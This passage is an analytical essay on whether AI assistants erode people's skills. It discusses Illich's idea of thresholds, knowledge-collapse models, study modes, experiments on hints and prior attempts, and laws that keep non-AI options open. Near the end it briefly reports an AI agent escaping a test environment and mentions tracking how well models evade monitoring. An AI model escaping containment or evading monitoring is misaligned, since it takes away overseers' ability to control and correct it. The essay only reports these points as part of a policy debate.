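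*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are well below 1, although effort at learning may respond more. The critical elasticity is also higher if general knowledge depends less on everyday effort. In one extension, doubling everyone's effort raises their contributions to general knowledge by only about 40 per cent, and the trap then requires an elasticity above 8. Universities and research institutes weaken this dependence by paying people to produce general knowledge.

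In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap. Robbins argues that including older people who live alongside the young would change the model's results about stability. The objection is fair, because apprentices learn much of their trade from people who learned it decades earlier, but this overlap helps only while the young still have a reason to ask.

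A population can also protect itself by noticing and correcting mistakes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people learn from an AI that learns from them. The simulations reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run because the copiers stop finding things out. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied a wrong answer then worked out the right one.

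### Peterson's model of lost variety

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models the range of what people know. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample, or do neither. The AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that what it inherits is the whole range.

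Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The gap is 0.09 when AI is no cheaper than full research, 0.22 when it is 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it is 50 per cent cheaper. Peterson describes public knowledge as 2.3 times as far from the truth with the 20 per cent discount and 3.2 times as far with the 50 per cent discount, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

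These three results lie almost on a straight line, despite the word "collapse". The gap grows by about 0.065 for each additional 10 points of discount at first and by 0.06 after that. The harm accumulates only because each generation mistakes what it inherits for everything there is to know. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stabilizes. The harm is also smaller when people learn quickly that rare ideas are valuable, and it nearly disappears when the AI covers two standard deviations on either side of the average.

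So broader coverage by an AI solves Peterson's problem, but more accurate personal advice worsens the one that worries Acemoglu and colleagues. An assistant could do both, for example by telling a gardener exactly what is wrong with her roses and also mentioning a remedy that most books leave out.

### Whether anyone has measured enough levels of use

No study has yet measured enough levels of AI use, over enough time, to find a threshold. Most trials of assistants compare two or three conditions over a few hours or weeks, and the studies of satellite navigation that recorded hours of use fitted straight lines to them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times, and the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent. It infers a loss of skill partly from people's confidence in solving problems and checking answers.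 But people can lose confidence without losing skill, and three surveys are too few to show whether a decline sped up at some point or happened suddenly.

Park and colleagues cover the widest range of levels of use and the longest period. They compared mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with internet use in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Internet use ranged from 2 per cent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 per cent in Sweden. However, people can have the internet without handing over their mathematics to it, and the pandemic closed schools before the last test. The scores also don't require a threshold. Separate straight lines for each country fitted them more closely than the model did, though the lines needed 30 adjustable numbers and the model needed three.

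A better study would randomly assign people to use an assistant for none, 20, 40, 60, 80 or all of their tasks for a year. Huang and Vishnoi recommend testing skill on randomly chosen tasks without AI, because people who choose which tasks to do alone may pick the easy ones. The researchers would then reduce everyone's use in steps to see whether skill returned at the same level of use at which it had been lost. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between neighbouring groups, they would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 in all, compared with nearly 1,000 in the Turkish school trial.

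Even this study might be out of date by the time it finished, since a threshold that depends on the assistant's quality could move with every new release. To test Illich's claim about whole societies, researchers would also have to vary how many people in a town or profession used assistants, and follow those who didn't.

### A measurable point or a political limit

Defenders of Illich can reply that he never meant the threshold to be a constant of nature. In *Energy and Equity*, he wrote that "the magnitude of voluntary limits is a matter of politics". He proposed that people first recognise that they need a limit, then researchers find the range in which the critical level lies, and finally each community decides how much inequality, hurry and control it will accept in exchange for powerful machines.

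This defence is only half right, because the middle step is a question of fact. Illich thought, for example, that we could identify the amount of compulsory schooling at which people begin to learn less by watching and doing. He also wrote that the threshold for each major class of products lies within an identifiable order of magnitude. This prediction is loose, since a range from 5 to 50 miles per hour would satisfy it, but evidence could still disprove it. Measurement cannot settle only the question of how much dependence people should tolerate.

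People can set a sensible limit without finding a threshold. In 2014 Scotland cut its drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept the higher figure. The risk of a crash climbs with each drink and doesn't begin at either number. A school could limit the use of assistants in the same way if it thought the trade-off was bad. But defending Illich this way means giving up his second watershed, because a steady trade-off has no turning point.

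Illich also made it hard for his claim to fail the political test. He wrote that habitual passengers could no longer imagine themselves as anything else, and that opposing a speed limit exposed their addiction. If a town voted to keep its fast cars, he could therefore call the vote a symptom of addiction. People can come to prefer what they depend on, but a claim isn't testable if both agreement and disagreement count as support for it.

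Illich left no range to test for AI assistants. *Energy and Equity* covers only the movement of people, and he says in a note that messages would need a different line of reasoning. He had been preparing a study of mail delivery but gave it up to write *Medical Nemesis*. Later writers can't simply borrow his speed limit, because they don't agree on what corresponds to speed. Park and colleagues use the AI's capability, and Peterson uses its price. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that pools people's beliefs and find a threshold in how quickly it updates. Above that threshold, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings.

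A testable claim about assistants would have to specify the ability, the quantity that grows, the range and the period. For example, somemight predict that after two years, trainee solicitors who get more than half their first drafts from an assistant will write worse contracts with it than earlier trainees wrote alone. The prediction would be wrong if trainees who got 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their first drafts from the assistant wrote better contracts than the earlier trainees.

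## Designing assistants that leave people able to work alone

Developers can try to protect people's skills without knowing how much use is too much. They can make an assistant give hints, ask for the user's own attempt, explain its answers or leave some of the work to the user. But the design only partly determines who does the thinking, as Fan points out. A student can click through hints without reading them, or check every line of a complete answer.

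### Hints before answers

An assistant that gives hints leaves at least the last step to the learner. In the Turkish school trial, the open chatbot harmed students' learning. The tutor that gave hints avoided this harm, but its students learned no more than those who used books.

Hints can also be too vague to use. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students' odds of revising their work were about three times as high with direct suggestions as with questions that only asked them to reflect. Feedback that combined the two did better than either. Students who revise more don't necessarily learn more, but a student who can't act on a hint won't learn much from it.

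General assistants can withhold answers when instructed to. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on programming topics under three teaching strategies. Evaluators judged that ChatGPT avoided giving an immediate solution in 98.7 per cent of cases and Gemini in 96.7 per cent. Gemini sometimes went too far in this direction. When asked about arrays (lists of values), it would start with the more basic topic of variables, and often hadn't reached the exercise when the session ended after five to ten exchanges.

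### Asking for the user's own attempt first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied such measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Participants chose ingredients to make a meal healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

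In a later, less encouraging test, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This didn't reduce the damage from the AI's false statements, and people relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first. The researchers suspect that people found the extra work tiring and made up for it afterwards. They recommend asking for an attempt only when the AI isn't highly confident. That might catch mistakes, but it would do little for a learner, because a very accurate assistant would rarely ask her to try.

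Both experiments measured how well people worked with the AI, so neither shows that making an attempt builds unaided ability. Wu and colleagues' study of logic puzzles is more relevant, because people later had to solve the puzzles alone. Their skill was more closely related to how much they reasoned independently while the AI was available than to how often they asked it for help. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants ask for a first attempt, delay help and give partial hints. Their experiment didn't test those features, though, and people who were already better at reasoning may have done more of it.

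### Explanations that teach

People can read an explanation of an answer without learning how to reach it themselves. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments on decisions about nutrition. People who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing made better decisions but showed no measurable learning. The same happened when people chose first and saw the recommendation and explanation afterwards. People learned only when they got the explanation without the recommendation and had to decide for themselves. Because these were separate experiments, comparing them gives weaker evidence than a single trial would. Still, the results suggest that people learn little from attempting a decision if they see the answer right after.

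Another approach is to have the AI evaluate the user's work instead of doing it. Fan reports a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is very large for an education trial. Brief coaching can produce large gains on the exact skill it covers, so the gains may be much smaller in other subjects.

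### Practice without the assistant

An assistant could also leave some tasks entirely to the user. A programmer who did every tenth task by hand would give up about a tenth of the time the assistant saves her. The studies of pilots suggest that the right share of tasks to do by hand depends on the skill.

In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for someone who always hands over the same share of her work, the skill she keeps depends on how strong forgetting is relative to learning. If she works alone one day in five, her skill settles at about 11 per cent of its full level when forgetting is twice as strong as learning, and at about 56 per cent when it is only a fifth as strong. A developer who wanted to recommend a schedule would first have to measure how fast people forget the skill.

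People might also practise more if they could see what they had stopped doing. An assistant could tell a solicitor that she wrote 25 of her own first drafts in January but only two in June, a change that may have been too gradual for her to notice. But the findings of Wu and colleagues suggest that a simple count of requests would mislead. It would make someone who thinks hard before each of many questions look more dependent than someone who asks once and copies the whole answer.

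OpenAI is developing a more elaborate system for schools, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), that scores students' conversations and tracks their persistence, planning and recall over time. OpenAI and its partners were studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. A student who works out a problem on paper may leave no trace in her conversations, so the scores could fail to reflect her best thinking. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests without AI, which would show whether the scores match what people can do on their own.

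### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a mode for learning. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints step by step, while Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding with short prompts, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). Claude's Learning Mode also tries to lead students to an answer through questions. At launch, Study Mode ran on written instructions to the ordinary model. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing study mode* that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour, and planned to train the study behaviour into its main models later.

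Adults choose these modes from a menu and can leave them just as easily. OpenAI has gone further with teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically moves users to the teen version if it estimates that they are under 18. If a student seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, a reminder can steer her to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. Defaults have some effect because many people never change them, but a determined student can open a different assistant.

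Figures for overall use are weak evidence of how many people use these modes. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for children, found that 67 per cent of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day could spend all of that time in Study Mode or none of it.

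OpenAI ran its own randomised trial with more than 300 college students who were preparing for two exams. One group studied with Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries, and two groups used different versions of Study Mode. Students with Study Mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience there was no clear difference, though technical problems reduced some students' study time. These are early results from the company that sells the product. The trial had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT, so it didn't test whether Study Mode is better for learning than the version students already have.

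Independent tests have mostly been informal. *TeachLM* (2025) describes trying all three modes dozens of times and calls their teaching "rudimentary", partly because the modes gave away answers and missed what students already knew. The team was developing its own teaching model, so it had an interest in finding faults. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) reports that the teen version was too slow to tell parents about unsafe conversations, which is a serious safety problem but not a teaching one.

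Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes a college writing teacher's experience with the tool. Study Mode caught a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and explained how to fix it, but it was much worse at helping with an essay. It said it would not write the essay, then offered a thesis statement with blanks to fill in, and later rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example". Many students would paste that paragraph into their essays. A student might still learn by studying the example, as people did from AI-written cover letters, but Study Mode did nothing to make sure of it.

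### What developers promise about dependence

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. This changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

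This test is sensible when a person knows what she is giving up. It works less well when people can't tell what they are losing, as the Turkish students couldn't. It also applies to only one person at a time. Stack Overflow would still have emptied even if every programmer who left it for an assistant had endorsed her own decision.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under another section of the Model Spec, models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, according to a summary by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. Neither users nor developers can override that section. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety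 tests for new models.

These provisions address emotional dependence much more directly than lost skills. A model could follow them perfectly and still write every report an adult asks for. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what ChatGPT does.

### Convivial agents and a score for ChatGPT

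Calvo and Peters recommend that designers start with relationships between people instead of with the individual user. Designers should study families and communities as well as individuals, find out what automation does to relationships, and involve patients and carers throughout the design. They should also ask how technology could help people reach more of those who need their help, and accept that the answer may be to hire more people. India, Brazil and Peru, for instance, have extended public health care by training community health workers, who use technology but aren't replaced by it.

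Calvo and Peters take their proposed measures from self-determination theory, a psychological account of well-being in which autonomy means acting willingly and competence means feeling capable. These measures would miss much of what worries Illich's followers, because someone who gladly lets an assistant write all her letters could score highly on autonomy and competence yet be unable to write one herself.

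Illich's description of a convivial tool gives four criteria. The table rates ChatGPT as of late 2026 on each one, with 2 for meeting it, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 for failing. The scores are judgements, since Illich gave no scale.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 2 | People can ask in plain language and need no certificate |
| Free to leave alone | 1 | Most American employees still can, but some employers and universities require AI |
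| Serves the user's own purposes | 1 | Users choose the task, but OpenAI sets the limits and the defaults |
| Puts no obligation on others | 1 | Many uses affect nobody else, but mass use has weakened cover letters and public help for programmers |

OpenAI could raise the third score by giving users more control. The second and fourth depend mostly on employers, schools and other users. If ChatGPT asked every job applicant to write her own draft first, an applicant who avoided AI would still compete against letters polished with its help. A low score doesn't prove that a tool does harm. Illich considered the telephone convivial, yet few employers today would hire someone they couldn't phone.

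### Would people use such an assistant?

People often prefer the quick answer, so a developer who insists on hints may lose users to one who doesn't. Letting people choose in advance could help. A student planning her revision on Sunday may want hints, even if she would take the answer at midnight before a deadline. Study Hours let her choose hints ahead of time.

Extra effort may also be hardest on people who already struggle. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. Some people also just need the task done, such as a tenant with an eviction notice who needs a reply to her landlord rather than a lesson in housing law. Developers could reserve the extra steps for skills a person wants to build, and give beginners direct suggestions along with questions. But an assistant can't easily tell a tenant from a law student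 with an essay due, especially if the student claims to be a tenant.

Companies have financial reasons to avoid restraint. Calvo and Peters argue that profit-driven businesses seldom reward it, and Google's *Gemini for Students* offers students a free year with four times the usual usage limits. A company that charges a flat monthly fee profits when people keep subscribing, even though heavy users cost more to serve, and someone who has learned to manage alone may cancel. Schools could change that incentive by choosing assistants based on how well students work without them.

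A follower of Illich would worry more about a study mode that worked very well. Illich similarly objected to consumer protection because better products can make people more dependent on an industry. A student might pass every exam alone yet not know how to start a new subject without an assistant. But pupils also depend on good teachers for a while, and they usually end up able to learn more by themselves.

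Researchers could find out which of these happens by adapting the design of *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). Participants wrote one document with a chatbot and panels that helped them set goals and break down the task, then another with only the chatbot. A stricter version would have students learn one subject with a study mode and the next from a textbook, and compare them with students who used textbooks for both. If the study-mode students did as well in the second subject, they would have learned the first without becoming dependent on the assistant, though their school might still decide that it no longer needed human tutors.

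## Rules that protect the option of not using AI

A claimant whose benefits office has closed its counter needs a rule that makes the office keep another way to reach it, which a good study mode can't provide. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich wanted anyone who felt threatened by compulsory consumption to be able to claim protection, whether the pressure came from a business, a government or the customers themselves. Several existing rules offer similar protection, though lawmakers wrote most of them for other reasons.

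### Counterfoil research and safer cars

Illich called the work of finding where limits should lie "counterfoil research". Its two tasks are to spot early signs that a tool is becoming destructive and to design tools that leave everyone more freedom. The name also covers the three steps he set out in *Energy and Equity*: accepting the need for a limit, doing research, and leaving the choice to each community.

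In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. They had no estimate of how much digital life is too much. That seems reasonable for a rule that keeps an alternative open, because the rule does fairly little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Capping AI use without such an estimate is riskier, because a cap set at the wrong level could block a lot of useful work.

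Illich also warned that consumer protection could backfire. When drivers discover that their cars are dangerous, they campaign for safer cars and wider roads. If they win, people trust cars more, society depends on cars more, and anyone who would rather walk is worse off. He acknowledged that such campaigns might eventually lead to limits if cars became too expensive to buy or medicines too expensive to test.

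American figures fit part of this. In 1966, when Congress passed its main vehicle safety law, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. By 2023 the rate was below 1.3, and Americans drove about twice as far per person. Rising incomes and spreading suburbs probably explain most of the extra driving. At the 1966 rate, driving would have killed about 180,000 people in 2023 instead of 41,000, so the safety rules would be worth having even if they increased dependence on cars.

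The warning may fit AI better, because people check a tool less when it rarely fails. Suppose an assistant gets 4 per cent of its answers wrong and users catch half the mistakes, so 2 per cent of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If a quality rule then halves the error rate and users stop checking altogether, that figure is still 2 per cent. Users have saved some time, but they will be out of practice when they next need to check something.

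Some quality rules also try to limit dependence on AI. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a framework for organisations, includes a requirement to limit over-reliance and deskilling. AI systems would have to require human participation in important decisions, discourage hasty approvals and never penalise users for ignoring a suggestion. But none of the eight measures under this requirement tests what staff can do without the system, or stops employers from penalising staff who ignore its suggestions.

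*Brainrot* (2026) calls deskilling and addiction overlooked risks of AI. Lawmakers have done more about addiction. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The reminders may help a lonely teenager, but they do little to prevent deskilling, since a student can copy an essay in a few minutes.

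Other rules deal with skills and compulsion more directly. The table shows the main problem each kind of rule addresses and who would bear most of the cost.

| Rule | Problem | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Offline services and human review | Compulsion | Taxpayers and customers |
| Compulsory practice without automation | Lost ability | Employers |
| Unaided exams | Lost ability, and compulsion in schools | Schools, exam bodies and candidates |
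| Limits on employers' AI mandates | Compulsion | Employers |
| Support for libraries and question sites | Compulsion | Taxpayers or AI companies |
| Ceilings on AI | Self-defeating growth, at least in theory | AI companies and their users |

### The right to a counter, a phone line and a person

A 2024 Brussels law lets every public service in the region go digital but requires each one to keep a physical counter, a telephone service and contact by post. An office can replace these channels with something at least as good, and it can skip measures that would be a disproportionate burden. Fourteen associations and two trade union federations asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down these two exceptions.

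The court rejected their challenge in September 2025, but only on a narrow reading of the law. According to its press release, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise* (2025), any replacement for the three channels must be non-digital, such as a travelling adviser or local office hours. An office can't use cost as a reason to drop them without offering an equivalent. The claimants still got much of what they wanted, and the adult-literacy group Lire et Ecrire welcomed the ruling as a refusal of all-digital administration.

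Many people need these channels because they struggle with computers. The Brussels Times' *Digitalisation of Brussels public services fuels fears of citizens' exclusion* reports that almost 40 per cent of the region's residents have difficulty with digital systems. The channels also help people who dislike AI, because they can go to the counter without giving a reason.

The governments that defended the law argued that small offices couldn't afford all three channels and that a rigid list would soon become outdated. The full judgment, *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025), also records the claimants' complaint that the law's own reporting procedure can lead only to recommendations. The governments' concern about small offices is reasonable, but sharing a counter or sending out an adviser would address much of it. A harder problem is that a phone line answered by an AI voice system might formally count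 as a telephone service.

Newer laws deal more explicitly with access to a person. European rules that national governments had to apply from June 2026 let consumers who buy financial services online ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person and sets a target of answering 95 per cent of calls within three minutes. The target addresses the two-hour queue, which a right to human help alone does not. Companies had a year to comply, so it is too early to judge the effect.

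Reaching a person helps little if a computer has already decided the case. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people contest the decision and have a human review it.

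Courts have given the article some force. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in blocking some drivers' accounts, so the decisions counted as automated. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Opponents reply that human officials are slow and can be biased, which is often true. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 and now allows more automated decisions, provided that people can still ask for human review. The paternalism objection is weak here, since nobody has to use the right. But the right's value depends on the reviewer's skill. If benefits officers no longer know how to assess a claim, they will probably rely on the same software to review it.

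### Making professionals practise

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging American airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The alert was only advice, but since March 2019 a binding rule has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope when the airspeed readings fail. The airspeed training meets a real need, since 15 of the 16 experienced pilots in the 2014 simulator study mishandled that fault.

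There is little evidence that the advice changed what pilots do. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. The advice also focuses on handling the aircraft. Skills in navigation and fault diagnosis fade faster, so having pilots plan an approach without the computer would probably help more.

Airlines pay for the simulator time. Some critics might say that an autopilot flies more precisely, so passengers shouldn't bear a risk so that a pilot can practise. That is a good reason to practise in a simulator or on a quiet flight in clear weather. Requiring pilots to practise is not paternalistic, because passengers depend on their skill.

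Medicine has no equally general rule. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that bringing back the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a simple remedy for deskilling. But the Polish colonoscopy doctors still worked without AI on some days, so if the tool caused their decline, occasional practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Hospitals might have to tell doctors afterwards what they had missed, which would cost more than switching off the AI.

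*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is less optimistic. It finds no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always hand over first, because the system that frees the most attention often deserves priority. It suggests that people who reflect on what they are losing may gain judgement in place of technical skill. This seems plausible for a bookkeeper who no longer adds up columns, but less so for a radiologist, who learned to judge scans by reading thousands of them.

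### Exams without an assistant

Schools already let pupils use a tool and still test them without it. In England, pupils taking the main mathematics exam at 16 sit three papers and can use a calculator in two of them. Some authorities have now applied the same idea to AI. ACCA, an international accountancy body, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several AI companies switched off the features that answer questions from photographs.

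Exams reveal a loss of ability better than they prevent one. The Turkish students knew that an unaided exam would follow each practice session and count towards their grade, but those with the open chatbot still copied from it. If exams carry enough of the marks, they also relieve some of the pressure to use an assistant for homework.

Supervised exams without AI require schools to provide rooms and invigilators, and they are harder for candidates who live far from a test centre or do badly under time pressure. Opponents add that employees will have assistants at work, so unaided exams test skills they won't need. This is a good objection to testing everything unaided. A compromise could follow the British driving test, where people who pass in an automatic car can drive only automatics, while those who pass in a manual can drive both. A professional body could similarly certify people to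 work only with AI, or both with and without it, and let clients decide which they need.

A single exam is also weak evidence of skill twenty years later. Airline pilots take simulator checks throughout their careers, while most lawyers pass the bar exam once. Repeating the exam would protect clients, but many lawyers would find it insulting and expensive.

### What employers can demand

The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, but let writers choose to use it if the studio agreed. This is about as direct a protection against compulsory consumption as anyone has won, but it covered one well-organised profession, and the union has to defend it at each contract renewal.

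German law gives works councils, which represent employees within a firm, a say over technology that can monitor staff. So a company that wants to count log-ins to an AI tool generally needs the council's agreement. The law doesn't give an individual employee the right to refuse the tool.

Employers can fairly object that they already choose workers' other equipment. An accountant can't insist on a paper ledger, and if she takes twice as long as her colleagues, somebody has to pay for the extra time. A narrower rule would let employers judge the quality, speed and cost of the work but not whether someone had used AI to do it. If assistants help, their users would still do better under such a rule. It would protect only people who can do the job as well without AI, who have the strongest case for protection. It wouldn't help a freelance illustrator, because the pressure on her to use AI comes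 from customers and rivals.

### Paying to keep the alternatives alive

A right to look things up without AI means little if the places where people could do that have closed. Councils in England and Wales have had a legal duty since 1964 to provide a "comprehensive and efficient" library service. Yet the BBC reported in 2024 that more than 180 council libraries across the UK had closed or passed to volunteers since 2016. The duty seems to have had little effect without the money to carry it out.

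Money alone may not be enough to sustain a question-and-answer site. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022 and agreed in 2024 to license its content to Google and OpenAI, but programmers kept leaving because they missed other programmers.

A public body could instead pay experts to answer questions about new software and publish the answers. At an assumed $50 an answer, 5,000 questions a month would cost $3 million a year. AI companies might reasonably pay for this, since they train their models on such answers. Opponents would say the public shouldn't subsidise a service its users have abandoned. That objection is persuasive if programmers left for something better in every respect, but less so if they also relied on answers that nobody now has a reason to write.

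### Ceilings on what AI can do

Offline counters and unaided exams don't restrict AI itself. Rules against self-defeating growth usually have to cap something, as STOC capped submissions and slower roads cap speed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes going much further. It favors tools over agents and proposes capping resources, governing AI as a commons, and having economies aim for enough instead of the maximum.

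The proposal for resource caps is a response to the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of using fewer resources. Similarly, if AI made drafting faster, foundations could start asking for longer grant applications. But a cap on computing power would restrict useful writing along with the pointless pages. If the price of AI rose, a law firm could probably still pay to use it for contracts, while a tenant with an eviction notice might lose her only adviser. Preferring tools to agents wouldn't stop a chatbot from writing students' essays either.

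Illich warned that once a government provides a service free, its guardians can treat people who don't use it as sabotaging a common effort. An AI assistant run as a public commons would therefore need its own rule protecting people's right not to use it.

Ceilings are the easiest rules to criticize as paternalistic, because they take a product away from people who want it. The criticism applies to Illich, who thought people needed protection from radical monopoly even if the majority was happy with the product.

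People may want a limit on everyone that they wouldn't accept alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about leaving TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave by themselves but would have paid $28 to have other students leave with them. Limiting TikTok for all those students would have given them what they wanted. A similar experiment with AI assistants would be good counterfoil research, though the result might differ, because an assistant is useful even if nobody else has one.

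In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. OpenAI proposed the limits for safety, not to preserve skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify the first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

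Companies would have to delay models, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. It says that pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the correct next word (or part of a word) at position i in a text of n words, the average loss is

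L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a comment that it beats counting computing power, because AI companies keep getting more out of the same amount.

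Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that the loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting feedback.

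*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another objection from Anthropic, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

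These are serious problems for a safety limit, but even a perfect measure would do little to protect people's skills. The limits apply to AI far beyond human ability, while GPT-4 already left the Turkish students worse at mathematics. In the translator example, output fell most when the assistant was only slightly better than she was, and recovered as the assistant improved. If real professions work like that, a ceiling just above human ability could keep them at the point where output suffers most.

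According to Constantin, OpenAI would also let the limits loosen as human abilities grow. "Human abilities" could mean what people can do alone or what they can do with AI. If regulators measured what people can do with AI, every better assistant would seem to raise human ability and would help to justify a higher limit for the next one.
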